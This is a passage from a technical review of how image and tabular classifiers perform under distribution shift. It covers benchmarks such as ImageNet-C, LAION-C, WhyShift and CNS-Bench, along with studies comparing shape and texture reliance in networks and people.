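Most robustness methods left a model close to the line. The main exceptions in the high-accuracy range were models trained on more data, and even their gains were small: 2.1 points of effective robustness for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes, 1.5 for several trained on the Instagram pictures, and 1.1 for one that used 300 million images from Google. That last gain reduced the ImageNetV2 drop from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 points below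 the line, so quantity alone doesn't explain the gains. Taori and colleagues attribute them to more diverse data but leave open when and why extra data helps.

The worst-frame tests show why two scores are useful. On the two video sets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but an average relative robustness of −8.5 and −0.7. They lost less accuracy than expected from their low starting accuracy, but an ordinary model was still more accurate on the worst frames.

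In this study, computer-made corruptions such as blur and noise were mostly poor substitutes for new photographs. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24, and for adversarial attacks it was −0.05. Some individual corruptions predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did, but none did so consistently.

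The evidence that robustness methods don't help is weaker for changes of style. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, a combination of two methods that alter the training images gained 11.2 points of effective robustness. One adversarially trained model gained 22.7 points and also had positive relative robustness. Extra data gave up to 29.1 points, though again not uniformly. So the claim that these methods don't help holds better for new photographs of the same kinds of object than for natural shifts in general.

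### Does higher source accuracy always help?

Researchers call the pattern in these results "accuracy on the line". Many took it as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare. They reasoned that if models had gained source accuracy by relying on features that cause errors after a shift, the models with higher source accuracy should have done worse on shifted data. Instead, those models did better.

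Averaging accuracy over a shifted test set can hide a decline on some of its images. Suppose that as models improve on the source, their accuracy rises from 60% to 80% on 70% of the shifted images but falls from 50% to 40% on the other 30%. Overall accuracy still rises from 57% to 68%, so the plotted line slopes upward.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for such groups in real benchmarks. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which shifted examples each model got right. Their method, OODSelect, then searches for a subset on which source accuracy predicts shifted accuracy as negatively as possible. Each of the $d$ examples gets a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and the search minimises

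$$\mathrm{corr}\big(a_S,\;a_T^{\,s}\big)+\lambda\Big(K-\sum_{j=1}^{d}s_j\Big)^2$$

Here $a_S$ lists the models' source accuracies and $a_T^{\,s}$ their accuracies on the weighted examples, both after a transformation similar to the logit. The second term keeps the subset near a chosen size $K$. The table gives the largest subsets found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Held out for testing | Shifted examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
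|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | One hospital data source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon (tumour slides) | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (objects) | One photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon (tumour slides) | Hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife) | One camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
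| PACS (objects) | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the full shifted set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images.

Searching freely among examples will find patterns in noise, so Salaudeen and colleagues picked the examples with one group of models and measured the correlations on another. In one check, the two groups shared no architecture family. The correlations changed in strength but stayed negative. The correlation remained positive in random subsets, and often in subsets of the images farthest from the source images in CLIP's features. Images can therefore be very unlike the training data without better models doing worse on them.

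Wrong labels are a harder alternative explanation to rule out. A better model will disagree with wrong labels more often, which also produces a reversed relation. The evidence offered against this explanation is that the most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. But nearly every model gets those examples wrong, so there is little variation from which to measure a correlation.

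The 77% figure also needs care, because a correlation measures how consistent a relation is, not how steep it is. For overall X-ray accuracy to rise, gains on the remaining 23% of images must exceed three points for every point lost on the selected 77%. The decline is therefore probably shallow, even if it is real.

Vision-language models, tested on the same subsets without further training, mostly showed strong positive correlations, the lowest being 0.62 on VLCS. The paper warns against reading this as robustness. Such models may have been trained on both the source and the shifted data, or on neither, and in either case the division means little for them.

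*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same first author, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading benchmarks it audits still show accuracy on the line, so they may not test for such reliance. It suggests building future test sets around natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can break earlier associations.

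These findings are compatible with the 2020 line. The line can be used to predict a model's average accuracy on another set like ImageNetV2, but it is little help in judging whether the model relies on backgrounds. The seven test sets in the table don't include ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet, so it is still a conjecture that those two contain large reversed groups. In their preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues write that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of aggregation, but in the abstract of the published NeurIPS version they claim only that it can be one. The published wording fits the evidence better, given how small the PACS subset is.

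### Are these sets still new to web-trained models?

A test set is shifted only relative to some training data. Most models in the 2020 study were trained on ImageNet, so a photograph with unusual lighting or a sketch of a dog was plausibly new to them. If a model was trained on hundreds of millions of web images, those images may include many of both.

The evidence on overlap depends on the kind of shift. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) measured how closely each test image resembles its nearest neighbour in a training set. For ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, this similarity did not differ significantly between LAION-400M, a collection of web images, and ImageNet's own training set. Closer neighbours therefore do not obviously explain any advantage a LAION-trained model has on those three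 sets. The paper's LAION-trained model was still much more accurate on test images with a close match in LAION. This correlation does not prove that the match helped, since such images may simply be more typical and easier.

Test sets based on changes of style are more doubtful benchmarks. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) cites later work showing that such test sets overlap with LAION-400M. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that the supposedly different domains in standard benchmarks cluster closely, and that CLIP scores well on them without further training. It suggests contamination from pre-training as a possible reason, but doesn't establish it.

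Corruptions have the same problem. ImageNet-C, long the standard robustness test, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage to ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues searched LAION for these corruptions by name and easily found similar pictures. So they built LAION-C from six distortions that the web should rarely contain:

- a mosaic that replaces each tile of the picture with another picture of similar colour
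- a "glitch" effect that shifts strips of the image and its colour channels
- bent vertical lines that keep the colours but destroy local detail
- overlapping geometric shapes
- stickers cut from other images
- a checkerboard of bright and dark squares

The dataset groups 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as bird, boat and chair, with 273 photographs per broad class. Applying each distortion at five strengths gives about 131,000 distorted images.

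To check that LAION-C was less familiar to web-trained models than ImageNet-C, the researchers compared image features using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections are. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also cite the lower accuracy on LAION-C, but that is weaker evidence of novelty. They had set the top strength of each distortion so that either people or a particular vision model could only guess, so the set would have been hard even if the distortions were familiar.

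The hard images might be impossible to recognize. As a test, a large LAION-trained model was fine-tuned on more than 336,000 training images with the same distortions.

| | Mosaic | Vertical lines | Glitched | Checkerboard | Shapes | Stickers | Undistorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 45.2% | 51.2% | 69.8% | 88.2% | 64.4% | 24.6% | 99.8% |
| After fine-tuning | 80.6% | 93.6% | 96.8% | 97.8% | 89.8% | 67.4% | 99.2% |

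The distorted images therefore still contain enough information to classify most of them. Before fine-tuning, the model averaged 57% accuracy across the six distortions, 43 points below its accuracy on undistorted images. The fine-tuned scores aren't a fair target for other models, because fine-tuning trains the model on the distortions and may teach it cues that no person would use.

Nineteen people classified the distorted images in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each. The best of the 58 models clearly beat the best person on stickers, shapes and the checkerboard. On the other three distortions, people and models were close, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. In older studies, people did far better than models. The models' mistakes overlapped only partly with human ones. Agreement beyond chance ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 1 means identical mistakes.

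The newest systems in the comparison, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from 2024, so the scores are already out of date for frontier models. LAION-C is also public now. If its images, or tutorials on making them, enter later web collections, it will no longer be new to models trained on those collections, as happened with ImageNet-C.

### Tables, where the relation itself changes

A table can omit a cause of the outcome, as the West Virginia employment data omitted education, whereas the correct label for an image depends mostly on what the picture shows. Liu and colleagues built WhyShift to study shifts in tables. They compared 22 learning methods in over 86,000 configurations and studied seven shifts closely. For each, they used the shared-distribution method of Cai and colleagues to split a tuned model's drop in accuracy into a part due to changed inputs and a part due to a changed relation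 between inputs and outcome. They also fitted a line relating accuracy on the source data to accuracy on the shifted data across all the configurations.

| Prediction task | Shift | Drop (points) | Share from changed relation | Variance explained by the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Changed address in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
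| Taxi ride over 30 minutes | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income over $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

The last row is an artificial split, in which 80% of the training data come from people aged 25 or under and the test data reverse the proportions. The line fits best in the two rows where changed inputs dominate, which suggests that accuracy on the line is mostly a property of covariate shift. However, seven cases are too few to confirm this, and the fit doesn't worsen steadily as the changed relation's share grows. The ranking of methods varied from shift to shift. Ensembles of decision trees did well on the shifted data in six of the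 seven cases, but they lost about as much accuracy as other methods, so their advantage probably came from fitting the source data better.

WhyShift also includes a procedure for finding the inputs responsible for a changed relation:

1. Weight the source and shifted rows by Cai and colleagues' method, so that rows that could have come from either set count most.
2. With those weights, train one outcome model on the source rows and another on the shifted rows.
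3. Train a shallow decision tree to predict how much the two models disagree on a given row.
4. Read off the branches of the tree where the predicted disagreement is large.

The output is a readable rule. For income in California and Puerto Rico, the rule picked out college-educated people in fields such as management, business and education. Liu and colleagues guessed that command of English might matter in such jobs, since Spanish is the main language in Puerto Rico. When they went back to the census for a variable on English proficiency and retrained with it, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. In another trial, adding 250 labelled Puerto Rican rows that fit the rule helped more than adding 250 Puerto Rican rows chosen at random.

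English proficiency made no significant difference for a shift from California to South Dakota, so the repair was specific to one destination. The authors call the case study a heuristic illustration. The tree located the disagreement, but people who knew something about Puerto Rico supplied the explanation. English proficiency may also partly stand in for other differences between California and Puerto Rico. The procedure also needs labelled data from the destination, which an evaluator often won't have.

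Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *INCONVENIENT*, turn the design around by keeping the test population fixed and distorting the training sample. Their model is the convenience sample, such as the records of a single hospital. From each of 200 tabular datasets they set aside half the rows as the test population, and fit a linear model to the other half. They then pick a feature $j$ with coefficient $\beta_j$ and search for training rows that would exaggerate, weaken or reverse its relation to the outcome. To reverse it in a classification task, each row $i$ gets the score

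$$-\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_j)\,(y_i-\hat p_i)\,x_{ij}$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome, $\hat p_i$ the probability predicted by the linear model and $x_{ij}$ the value of the feature. Suppose that the risk of a disease rises with age, and that $x$ measures age relative to the average. Healthy old people and sick young people then get the highest scores. The algorithm starts with the highest-scoring rows and adds more until a model fitted to them shows the intended reversal. If that never happens, it discards the attempt.

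The benchmark has three controls for severity: the minimum share of rows to keep, the size of the intended change in the coefficient, and the importance of the feature, measured by how strongly it correlates with the outcome. On regression tasks, distorting one of the most important features lowered models' $R^2$, the share of variance explained, by 0.18 to 0.29, while distorting one of the least important lowered it by less than 0.07. The minimum share of rows also worked as a control, but the size of the change in the coefficient did not reliably predict how much performance fell.

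Over about 15,500 distorted samples, $R^2$ fell by an average of 0.35 to 0.45 on regression tasks. On classification tasks, AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, fell by an average of 0.18 to 0.24. These averages overstate how much a typical biased sample would reduce performance, because Rezaeimanesh and colleagues excluded every sample that reduced it by less than 0.1.

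The benchmark also does not isolate the named feature. Choosing rows to distort one coefficient also moved the others, by a median of 26% to 61% of their original size on regression tasks and by more than 100% on classification tasks. A large loss after distorting the coefficient for age is therefore evidence about all the changed coefficients, not just the one for age.

### From a total drop to a list of features

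Another way to learn why accuracy drops is to annotate each test image with its notable properties. For ImageNet-X, Idrissi and colleagues had people mark ImageNet's validation images for sixteen factors, including pose, background and lighting. An evaluator can then compare the error rate for each factor with the overall rate.

With annotations on both the source set and the shifted set, the same arithmetic divides up the drop. Here is an invented example:

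| Main factor | Share of source set | Share of shifted set | Error rate on both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 80% | 50% | 10% |
| Object partly hidden | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Poor lighting | 10% | 10% | 20% |

The classifier's overall error rate is 14% on the source set and 23% on the shifted one. Images with hidden objects account for the entire 9-point increase, because they are 30 percentage points more common in the shifted set and their error rate is 30 points higher than that of ordinary images. Poor lighting also causes errors, but it doesn't contribute to the increase because it is equally common in both sets.

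"Account for" does not imply causation here. Suppose every partly hidden object in the collection is a kitchen tool in somebody's hand, and the classifier is simply bad at recognizing kitchen tools. The table would look the same, but photographing the tools unobstructed would not improve accuracy. Comparing hidden and visible tools would show that the obstruction was not the cause, if the collection had any visible ones. With sixteen factors and hundreds of classes, many such comparisons will have few images or none.

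Salaudeen and colleagues compared the recorded attributes of patients in the reversed subset of chest X-rays with those in the full shifted set. A category of pleural conditions was more common in the subset (68% against 61%), and the proportions by sex and race also differed significantly. These differences suggest attributes to investigate, but they don't show that the models rely on any of them.

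Most datasets have no such records. The same authors tried to generate descriptions automatically. One model captioned the images, another proposed differences between the groups, and CLIP ranked the proposals. The results were inconsistent. For one collection of ordinary photographs, the proposed differences included "x-ray or radiographic". A model can also rely on something that no annotator would think to mark. Salaudeen and colleagues note that AI systems can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray using features that people have not yet been able to see.

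## Experiments that change one known factor

When a classifier does worse on images from a new hospital or a new wildlife camera, many properties of the images have changed together, and annotations can only show which of them tend to accompany the errors. An evaluator can identify a cause by changing one property on purpose. For example, if a classifier correctly labels a picture of a dog, but its answer changes when the evaluator puts snow on the ground and leaves everything else the same, the snow caused the change.

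The model's sensitivity to snow is its average drop in accuracy across many matched pairs of pictures, one without snow and one with it. Pairing the pictures gives a smaller standard error than comparing two unrelated sets. The evaluator can repeat the measurement with more or less snow.

These experiments isolate one factor only if the edit changes nothing else relevant. If adding snow to a photo of a dog also hides its legs, the drop in accuracy reflects both the snow and the missing legs. If the snow covers the whole dog, the label is also wrong. Edits that a program can make exactly tend to look artificial, while realistic edits tend to change more than the evaluator intended.

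### Corruptions at fixed strengths

ImageNet-C is the classic example of a test set that changes one known factor. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). A program applies 15 corruptions, including blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five strengths each. The corruptions don't change the object's place or pose, and everyone tests on the same altered files.

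Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. With $E_{k,c}$ for the error rate on corruption $c$ at strength $k$, the corruption error of a model $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CE}_c(f)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{5}E_{k,c}(f)}{\sum_{k=1}^{5}E_{k,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

A second version first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the deterioration. The two versions can rank models differently, just as shifted accuracy and the accuracy drop can. According to *CNS-Bench*, ImageNet-C showed that a less accurate classifier can degrade more gracefully and may be preferable to one that fails suddenly.

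ImageNet-C is now mostly of historical interest. Performance on its corrupted images was a poor predictor of performance on new photographs, and training sets drawn from the web probably contain many similar corrupted images.

### Noise on the object or on the background

A corruption that covers the whole picture can't show which part of it the model uses. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, therefore corrupted the object and its surroundings separately. They had crowd workers outline the objects in about 26,000 ImageNet photographs, which they grouped into ten classes such as bird, truck and ship. Given an image $x$, a mask $m$ that is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and random noise $n$, they made two versions:

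$$\tilde x_{\text{fg}}=\mathrm{clip}(x+n\odot m),\qquad \tilde x_{\text{bg}}=\mathrm{clip}(x+n\odot(1-m))$$

Here $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and clipping keeps every pixel value within the valid range. The experiment used seven noise levels and ten random draws per level on roughly 5,000 test images, or about 350,000 trials per model.

Let $a_{\text{fg}}$ be accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{\text{bg}}$ accuracy with noise on the background, and $\bar a$ the mean of the two. The relative foreground sensitivity is

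$$\mathrm{RFS}=\frac{a_{\text{bg}}-a_{\text{fg}}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator of the RFS is the largest gap possible between the two accuracies, given their mean. A model that scores 60% with noisy objects and 80% with noisy backgrounds has a mean of 70%. Its gap could be at most 60 points (100% and 40%), so its RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. A model that scores 85% and 95% has a gap of only 10 points but a higher RFS of 0.5, because its gap could be at most 20 points. A negative RFS means that noise in the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object does.

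The models were ResNets, a standard family of convolutional networks, and vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. Moayeri and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final layer for the ten classes. Every model then scored above 90% on clean images, so differences in basic ability shouldn't explain much of the variation in RFS.

On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background. But ResNets with adversarial training, which trains a network on small perturbations chosen to fool it, had the lowest RFS of any group, far below ordinary ResNets. This was surprising because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to greater vulnerability to such perturbations. Networks trained with SimCLR, a method that learns without labels, had the next lowest RFS. The effect of noise also varied by class, and for many pictures of ships and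 birds, background noise did more harm than noise on the object.

Transformers' RFS rose as the noise got stronger, while ResNets' hardly changed. Among the transformers, DeiT scored much lower than the standard ViT. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that DeiT's heavy use of altered training images made it more sensitive to backgrounds. But the ViTs were also trained on a larger version of ImageNet, so this comparison changes two factors at once.

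They read the result for adversarial training as a sign that these networks make greater use of the background. That is reasonable, but the score alone doesn't establish it, because RFS is relative. Suppose a model scores 40% with noisy objects and 80% with noisy backgrounds, and a new training method raises its score with noisy objects to 70% without changing the other. Its RFS falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although it is exactly as sensitive to background noise as before. Noise also adds a grainy texture to the background instead of just removing what was there, so a network that ignored what the background showed but reacted to grain anywhere would still appear to depend on the background.

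### Generated shifts

Text-to-image diffusion models can make changes that added noise can't, such as putting a dog on a beach. They start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by a written prompt. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) shows that the obvious method, asking such a model for "a photo of a dog on a beach" and running the classifier on the results, can go badly wrong.

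One experiment tested how well an ImageNet classifier recognizes plates lying on grass. Its accuracy was only 2% on images that Stable Diffusion generated from a plain-language prompt. But ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were nearly all empty, even when the prompt did not mention grass. On generated plates that resembled ImageNet's, grass lowered accuracy from 90% to 75%. On generated empty plates with no grass in the prompt, accuracy was 6%, so most of the apparent effect of grass came from the missing food.

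To avoid such side effects, Vendrow and colleagues teach the generator what each class looks like in the original dataset:

1. Take the training images of one class, for example ImageNet's golden retrievers.
2. Keep the diffusion model's weights fixed and search for a vector that works as a new word for the class. If someone adds noise $\epsilon$ to a training image to get $x_t$, the best vector is the one that helps the diffusion model most in estimating that noise:

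$$v_c=\arg\min_v\;\mathbb E\,\big\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\psi(x_t,t,v)\big\rVert^2$$

3. Put the new word into an ordinary prompt, such as "a photo of a [new word] on the beach".
4. Use CLIP to compare each image with two captions, one naming the class and one describing the shift, and discard images that match either of them poorly.

In step 2, $t$ is the stage of the noising process and $\epsilon_\psi$ is the model's estimate. The method can capture details that are hard to describe, such as the kind of columns on ImageNet's arch bridges. Vendrow and colleagues learned a word for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and built a benchmark of 23 shifts in background, lighting, style and accompanying objects.

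They asked crowd workers which images contained the object and which showed the shift. Workers recognised both more often in the generated images than in Bing search results. Pictures retrieved from a large web collection showed the shift about as often as the generated ones, but more often lacked the object. Filtering with CLIP improved both figures. However, the study checks only the two properties that the evaluator asked for, so it would not have revealed the empty plates or other side effects that the evaluator didn't think to test for.

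The beach pictures also show different dogs in different poses from the ordinary ones, so the evaluator is comparing two groups of images and loses the advantage of pairing each image with an edited copy.

*CNS-Bench* keeps the pairs and makes the shift continuous. It uses the same kind of learned class word, then adds a small set of extra weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each combination of class and shift. The adapter's training pushes the generator from "dog" towards "dog in snow". If $\theta$ are the generator's original weights, the evaluator sets the strength $s$ in

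$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

At $s=0$ the image is unshifted, and the snow gets heavier as $s$ rises. The dog roughly keeps its place and outline because every image in a series starts from the same random noise and the adapter stays off during the early denoising steps, which set the layout. The published set has 14 shifts in weather and style, each at five strengths.

With a continuous shift, an evaluator can look for the point at which the classifier first fails on a given image $x$ of class $c$:

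$$s^*(x)=\min\{s : f(x_s)\neq c\}$$

Collecting these points over many images gives a distribution, which is more informative than an average. For example, two hypothetical models could both average 70% accuracy over five strengths of snow, with model A scoring 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50% and model B scoring 95, 95, 95, 40 and 25%. B is more accurate in light snow but much less accurate in heavy snow. In the benchmark, the ranking of more than 40 classifiers also changes with the type and strength of the shift.

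The strength $s$ is not a physical unit. Each class has its own adapter, so a strength of 2 may mean a different depth of snow for dogs than for cars. The adapters also change more than the snow, because the builders intended each one to capture whatever accompanies the shift for that class in the real world. This makes the images more realistic but somewhat weakens the claim that only one factor has changed.

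The learned class words brought unshifted generated images closer to ImageNet, lowering the Fréchet inception distance from 33.8 to 27.1 and raising a ResNet-50's accuracy from 68% to 74%. These images still differ from ImageNet, so the right baseline for measuring a drop in accuracy is the accuracy on unshifted generated images. Using real photographs as the baseline would attribute some of the effect of the generator's style to snow.

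The other check looks for images in which the shift has destroyed the object. *CNS-Bench* runs four tests on each image. Two compare it with captions, using CLIP, and two compare it with its own unshifted version, using CLIP and an image model called DINOv2. An image that fails two of the four tests is out. On images that people had labelled by hand, the results were:

| Filter | Bad images removed | Good images removed | Correct decisions |
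|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP captions only | 90% | 36% | 65% |
| Four tests combined | 88% | 12% | 88% |

The good images that the simpler filter removes tend to be the hard ones, so classifiers appear more robust than they are. Both filters also let some bad images through. If 10% of the generated images are bad, about 1.5% of those that pass the combined filter will be bad too. If half are bad, which might happen at high strengths, 12% will be. These images count as classifier errors although there is nothing in them to recognise.

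*CNS-Bench* also compares types of model. Visual state-space models, which read image patches in sequence while updating a running memory, were more robust than transformers and convolutional networks. Pre-training without labels gave more robustness than pre-training with labels on a larger dataset. The second result needs some caution because the filter may favour classifiers pre-trained without labels. None of the filter's models trained on ImageNet labels, which avoids one bias, but DINOv2 learned without labels, and images it still recognises are more likely to pass the filter. The size of any such effect is unclear.

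### Moving one column of a table

In tabular data, changing one feature on its own can produce unrealistic rows. For example, adding thirty years to the age of every applicant in a set of loan applications would produce 50-year-olds who are still at school. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, Van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023) instead train a generative model on the held-out test data and draw synthetic rows from it. They shift the distribution of one feature but preserve the distribution of the other features given that one, so older synthetic applicants have incomes and debts typical of their age.

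The predicted accuracy is again a weighted average, this time of the model's accuracy at each value of the chosen feature. Shifting the feature's distribution across its range gives a curve of predicted accuracy. Suppose a loan model is right for 90% of applicants under 40, 85% of those between 40 and 60, and 65% of those over 60. If the three groups make up 50%, 40% and 10% of the source data, the model's accuracy is 85.5%. If the mix shifts to 20%, 40% and 40%, accuracy falls to 78%, and it declines steadily along the curve as the average age rises.

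This measures something slightly different from the snow experiment. Because income and debt change with age, the curve shows how the model performs in an older population, but not whether it uses the age column at all.

Like reweighting, the calculation assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. The generator is useful where reweighting would depend on a few rows, because it can learn patterns from the rest of the table, but it can't learn patterns that appear in no row. If the test data include 100 people over 60, the 65% has a standard error of about 5 points, and generating a million synthetic people over 60 would hide this uncertainty without reducing it. Van Breugel and colleagues therefore train several generators and use the disagreement between them to put an interval around the estimate. This guards against an unstable generator, but the generators could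 all share the same mistake. The generators also supply the synthetic rows' labels, so an error in what they learned about the outcome directly affects the score.

### Several shifts at once

Changes in the world rarely arrive singly. A new hospital may have a different scanner as well as older patients, and measuring each effect alone doesn't settle what the two do together. The plates give a rough illustration:

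| | Usual plates | Empty plates |
|---|---|---|
| No grass requested | 90% | 6% |
| On grass | 75% | 2% |

The bottom right figure comes from the plain-language prompt, so this is not a proper four-way experiment. Grass alone lowers accuracy by 15 points, and emptiness alone lowers it by 84. If the losses added up, accuracy would be −9%, which is impossible, so the combined loss looks smaller than the sum of the two.

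Measuring the effects in odds gives a different result. The odds of a right answer are 9 to 1 for the usual plates and 3 to 1 on grass, so grass divides the odds by 3. Emptying the plates divides them by about 141. Dividing by both gives odds of 0.021, or an accuracy of 2.1%, almost exactly the measured 2%, so the two changes show almost no interaction on this scale. A claim that two shifts "reinforce" or "soften" each other therefore needs to specify a scale, and near 0% or 100% accuracy the choice of scale can change the conclusion.

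Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, studied combinations of shifts, such as a new visual domain together with a spurious correlation that held in training. They compared 26 training methods over 168 pairs of source and shifted data from eight datasets. Combined shifts usually lowered performance more than single ones. Methods that helped with one shift tended to help with others, and simple alterations of the training images did best overall. Single-factor tests are therefore of some use for choosing a training method, but less useful for predicting how far accuracy will fall when several things change.

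Testing every combination of shifts is impractical. The 14 shifts in *CNS-Bench* form 91 pairs, and with five strengths per shift, the pairs alone would require 2,275 versions of every image.

### Shape against texture

Another way to combine changes is to give an image two features that indicate different categories. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made images with the shape of one category and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet more often named the texture's category, while people more often named the shape's.

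Such an image has no correct label in the usual sense, so the result is a preference and not an accuracy. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, give the usual formula:

$$\text{shape bias}=\frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}}+N_{\text{texture}}}$$

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. A network that names the shape on 6% of images and the texture on 4% has a shape bias of 0.6, the same as one that names the shape on 54% and the texture on 36%, although the first recognises either cue in only 10% of images and the second in 90%.

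*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) lists further reasons for caution. Training data, image alterations and details of the test, such as how recognisable each cue is and which labels the scoring allows, can change the measured preference a great deal. A network that classifies an image by its texture may still represent the shape in its internal layers. The test shows which cue determines the label when shape and texture conflict. In ordinary photographs the two agree, and a network that favours texture in the test might still classify well by shape if the texture were missing. To find out how much ordinary recognition depends on texture, an evaluator has to suppress the texture and measure the drop in accuracy.

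Researchers also disagree about whether training can remove the preference for texture. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, argues that the preference comes from the architecture of convolutional networks and that neither more data nor altered images will remove it. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), one network trained on images that imitate the development of human sight reached a shape bias of 0.70, and its accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.0%. Another reached 0.83, but its accuracy fell by 4.3 points. For comparison, children aged four to six choose the shape 88% of the time. Training can evidently change the preference a lot, which counts against the broad version of Kayyam's claim. But Kayyam's argument is about combining information across the whole object, and a network could reach a high shape bias by following local pieces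 of outline instead.

### Comparisons with people

Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University tested the use of overall shape more directly in a study published in *iScience* in September 2026. According to *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX, the researchers altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories and showed them to people and to more than 200 networks. Some pictures were black silhouettes with no inner detail. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, without an outline. In a third kind, many small copies of an object filled the frame, which kept the details but destroyed the overall form.

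No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Models trained on both images and text were closer to people overall, but they lost that advantage when the overall shape was disturbed or was the only cue.

In a follow-up, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals easily, but most networks failed, answering "crossword puzzle", "window screen", "chain mail" or "nematode" for cats and butterflies.

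Those four answers are all ImageNet categories, which suggests that at least some networks had to choose from ImageNet's fixed list. "Chain mail" is not an absurd description of a shape filled with a metallic-looking grid, and a network that must choose one label from that list cannot output "a cat made of crosses". The experiment does show that the small pattern outweighed the outline in the network's output. This is an error only if the outline determines the label. Most people would accept that rule for a cat, but the researchers chose it, and it was never stated in the networks' training.

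Networks also recognise some silhouettes. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes AI tools that recognised the outline of a banana and the silhouette of a bear. This is compatible with the New York result, since a model can recognise many silhouettes and still recognise fewer than people do.

Scale may matter as well. *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025) broke the outlines of objects from 12 categories into fragments and compared 50 people with 1,038 networks (the network count is from Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, 2026). Most networks performed barely above chance, but those trained on around five billion images came close to human performance. If that holds for other tests of shape, we can infer little about the largest current networks from an average over hundreds of mostly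 older ones.

In this contour study, people chose among 12 categories, whereas an ImageNet classifier chooses among 1,000. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers scored the networks in two ways. The first method translated each ImageNet answer into one of the 12 categories. The second trained a new output layer for the 12 categories on ordinary photographs. A network that failed only because it had been trained to choose from a different set of categories should improve under the second method.

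Other comparisons give people and networks different tasks. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), five leading networks saw objects whose shape and texture conflicted. Without shading or other cues to depth, the networks named the shape on 35% of trials and the texture on 27%. The researchers told human participants which of the two to name, and the participants were right 87% of the time for shape and 56% for texture. Because people named the texture only when asked to, the 39% texture bias that the usual formula would give them is meaningless, even though it is close to the networks' 44%. The researchers argue that the difference in task cannot explain people's advantage on shape, because the networks matched either cue on only 61% of trials. Even if all those answers had been the shape, the networks would have fallen short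 of 87%.

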